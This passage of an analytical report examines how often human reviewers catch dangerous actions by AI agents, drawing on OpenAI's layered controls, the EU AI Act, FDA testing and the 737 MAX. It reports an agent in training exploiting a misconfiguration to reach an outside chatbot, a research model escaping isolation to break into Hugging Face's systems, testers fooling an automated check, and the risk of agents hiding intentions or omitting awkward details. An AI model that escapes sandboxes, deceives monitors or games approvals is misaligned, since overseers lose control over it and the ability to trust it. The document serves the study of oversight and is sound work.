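In this example, the result should change the design. If the engineers can release any action the check flags, and the company can show only that they stop 20% of the dangerous ones, up to 80% of those may go ahead. The company would have a stronger argument if the check blocked these actions outright. It should decide how the results will affect the design before the study begins. For example, it could commit to letting engineers overrule the check only if the lower bound exceeds 90%. Otherwise, a manager who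 wants to launch will be tempted to accept any result.

A claim of this kind also expires. Several changes would void it:

| Change | Why the old catch rate may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A new model in the agent | Its faults may be harder to spot, or its explanations more convincing |
| A new version of the check | It may pass different actions to the engineers |
| A new interface or prompt wording | Engineers may lose information they relied on |
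| A heavier workload | Engineers have less time for each prompt |
| Rarer faults | Engineers expect no fault and object less often |
| New staff or new powers for the agent | The study did not test these people or these actions |

After such a change, the company should assume that reviewers catch nothing until a new study shows otherwise. If the new version is not safe enough on that assumption, the company can keep running the old one in the meantime. Any other assumption would rely on a catch rate that nobody has measured, though this one may seem harsh for a small update.

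Reviewers' habits can also change while the software stays the same, so the company needs a fixed expiry date for its claim and some way to notice a decline before then, such as planting tests in real work. Forty engineers who share 1,000 tests a year would face about 83 a month. If they still caught 20%, they would catch about 17 in an average month and nine or fewer only about 2% of the time, provided the results are independent. Nine or fewer catches in a month would therefore be a good reason to suspend the claim and investigate.

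### What OpenAI asks of human review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its most capable models from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail. OpenAI relies on four layers: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring its behaviour. If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene.

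People mostly oversee the agent at a higher level than its individual actions, or after it has acted. Each move from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release, requires approval in a safety review. An internal advisory group may examine those decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Security staff respond to alerts. After release, people and AI agents investigate suspicious accounts together. Employees who use Codex are generally expected to turn on its automated check, which refers risky actions back to them.

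日本時事新聞's account gives no measured catch rate for any of the human roles it describes, but it does include a timed example of people responding to an alert. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a network misconfiguration to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after another two and a half hours.

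OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It now also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The manual control helps only once someone has decided to use it, and most of the delay in September came after a person had started looking. A study of reviewers who respond to alerts should therefore measure how long they take to act, as well as whether they notice the problem.

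### Precedents in law, medicine and aviation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Whether the obligation applies depends on how the system is used. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, whereas one that edits a shop's website usually would not.

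The Article sets no minimum catch rate and does not explicitly require an experiment with reviewers. A provider could install a stop button, write a warning about automation bias and argue that it had complied. But it is hard to defend the claim that a system can be "effectively" overseen without evidence, and a regulator could reasonably ask for some.

For certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Separate verification keeps one person from simply following the other's mistake, but both can still make the same error if the photograph is poor.

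Providers have more time to gather evidence than the EU originally planned. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the deadline for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment is now 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

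Makers of medical devices already test whether people can use their products safely. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, in which a mistake could seriously harm someone. Representative users then perform these tasks with the final design, under realistic conditions and after realistic training. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. The manufacturer has to investigate the cause of every serious error and decide whether a design change would prevent it.

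An agent's developer could borrow most of the method for testing medical devices, and would learn why reviewers miss faults. But even if all 15 participants in such a test stopped a planted fault, the true miss rate could still be about 18%. Medical device testing is mainly meant to find and remove design problems, so a safety case that relies on a miss rate also needs a larger study.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a safety assessment relies on an inadequately tested assumption about people. The aircraft had an automated system, MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing the movement but not the sensor failure that might cause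 it, so its pilots did not face the alarms that such a failure sets off. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, did face those alarms.

In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that mistaken expectations about the crew were partly why a design that relied on a single sensor had seemed acceptable.

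A software company can repeat both mistakes. It can test engineers on one isolated fault, when real faults appear among failing tests, error messages and a colleague's urgent questions. And if it assumes engineers will catch a destructive command, it may decide it doesn't need a separate backup.

### Four responses to a low catch rate

People who accept that reviewers miss most faults still disagree about what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have mainly chosen to automate the check. Software does not tire, and it can examine thousands of actions for less than an engineer would cost, but one mistake can affect every user at once. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's check into approving commands, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee. The check also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model could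 make a harmful request look harmless.

Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign the human role instead. They argue that companies make people poor reviewers by giving them too many decisions, too little practice and a reason to approve. They propose, among other things, having people record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and having people regularly do the work without AI. Companies would also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

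Mitchell and colleagues give another reason to address careless approvals. If a developer trains its agents on users' approvals, careless ones may teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that omit awkward details. That would make later reviewers' jobs harder. They present this as a risk and do not claim that researchers have observed it in deployed agents.

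The proposal has costs that its supporters partly concede. People may dislike systems that slow them down, and software that records how long someone takes to approve a command is also workplace surveillance. Some of the measures conflict with each other. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a reviewer who does not benefit from the approval, but the person who benefits is often the user who set the task and knows best what they meant by it. No one has shown that the full set of measures raises the catch rate for agents, and judging first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. These are reasons to test the measures one at a time, since a low catch rate with today's prompts does not show how well people could do with better ones.

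A company can also restrict the agent so that less depends on people noticing its mistakes. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automated check reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user after only three of those rejections. The sandbox therefore spared people far more decisions than better prompts could have.

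Restriction suits rare, irreversible actions best. If Grigorev's agent had lacked permission to delete databases, his misreading of its message would have done no damage. But restrictions make an agent less useful, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration. Restrictions can also fail. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026, a research model escaped OpenAI's isolation during a security test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A stronger agent may need both a tighter sandbox and someone watching for escapes.

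The remaining argument for keeping people involved is that somebody has to answer for what an agent does. A rejected job applicant can ask a person for reasons and appeal to that person's employer. An automated check cannot take responsibility, however many faults it catches. This argument is serious, but it does not require a person to approve every action, and it gives no reason to expect that they will prevent harm.

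Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. They want developers and the organisations that deploy agents to share responsibility. The organisations should give overseers time, training and authority, secure access to the records of any incident, and arrange independent reviews. The evidence on catch rates supports this view. If a company knows that its engineers stop only one dangerous command in seven and still relies on them as its main safeguard, the manager who approved that arrangement is more to blame than the engineer who allowed a dangerous command to run.
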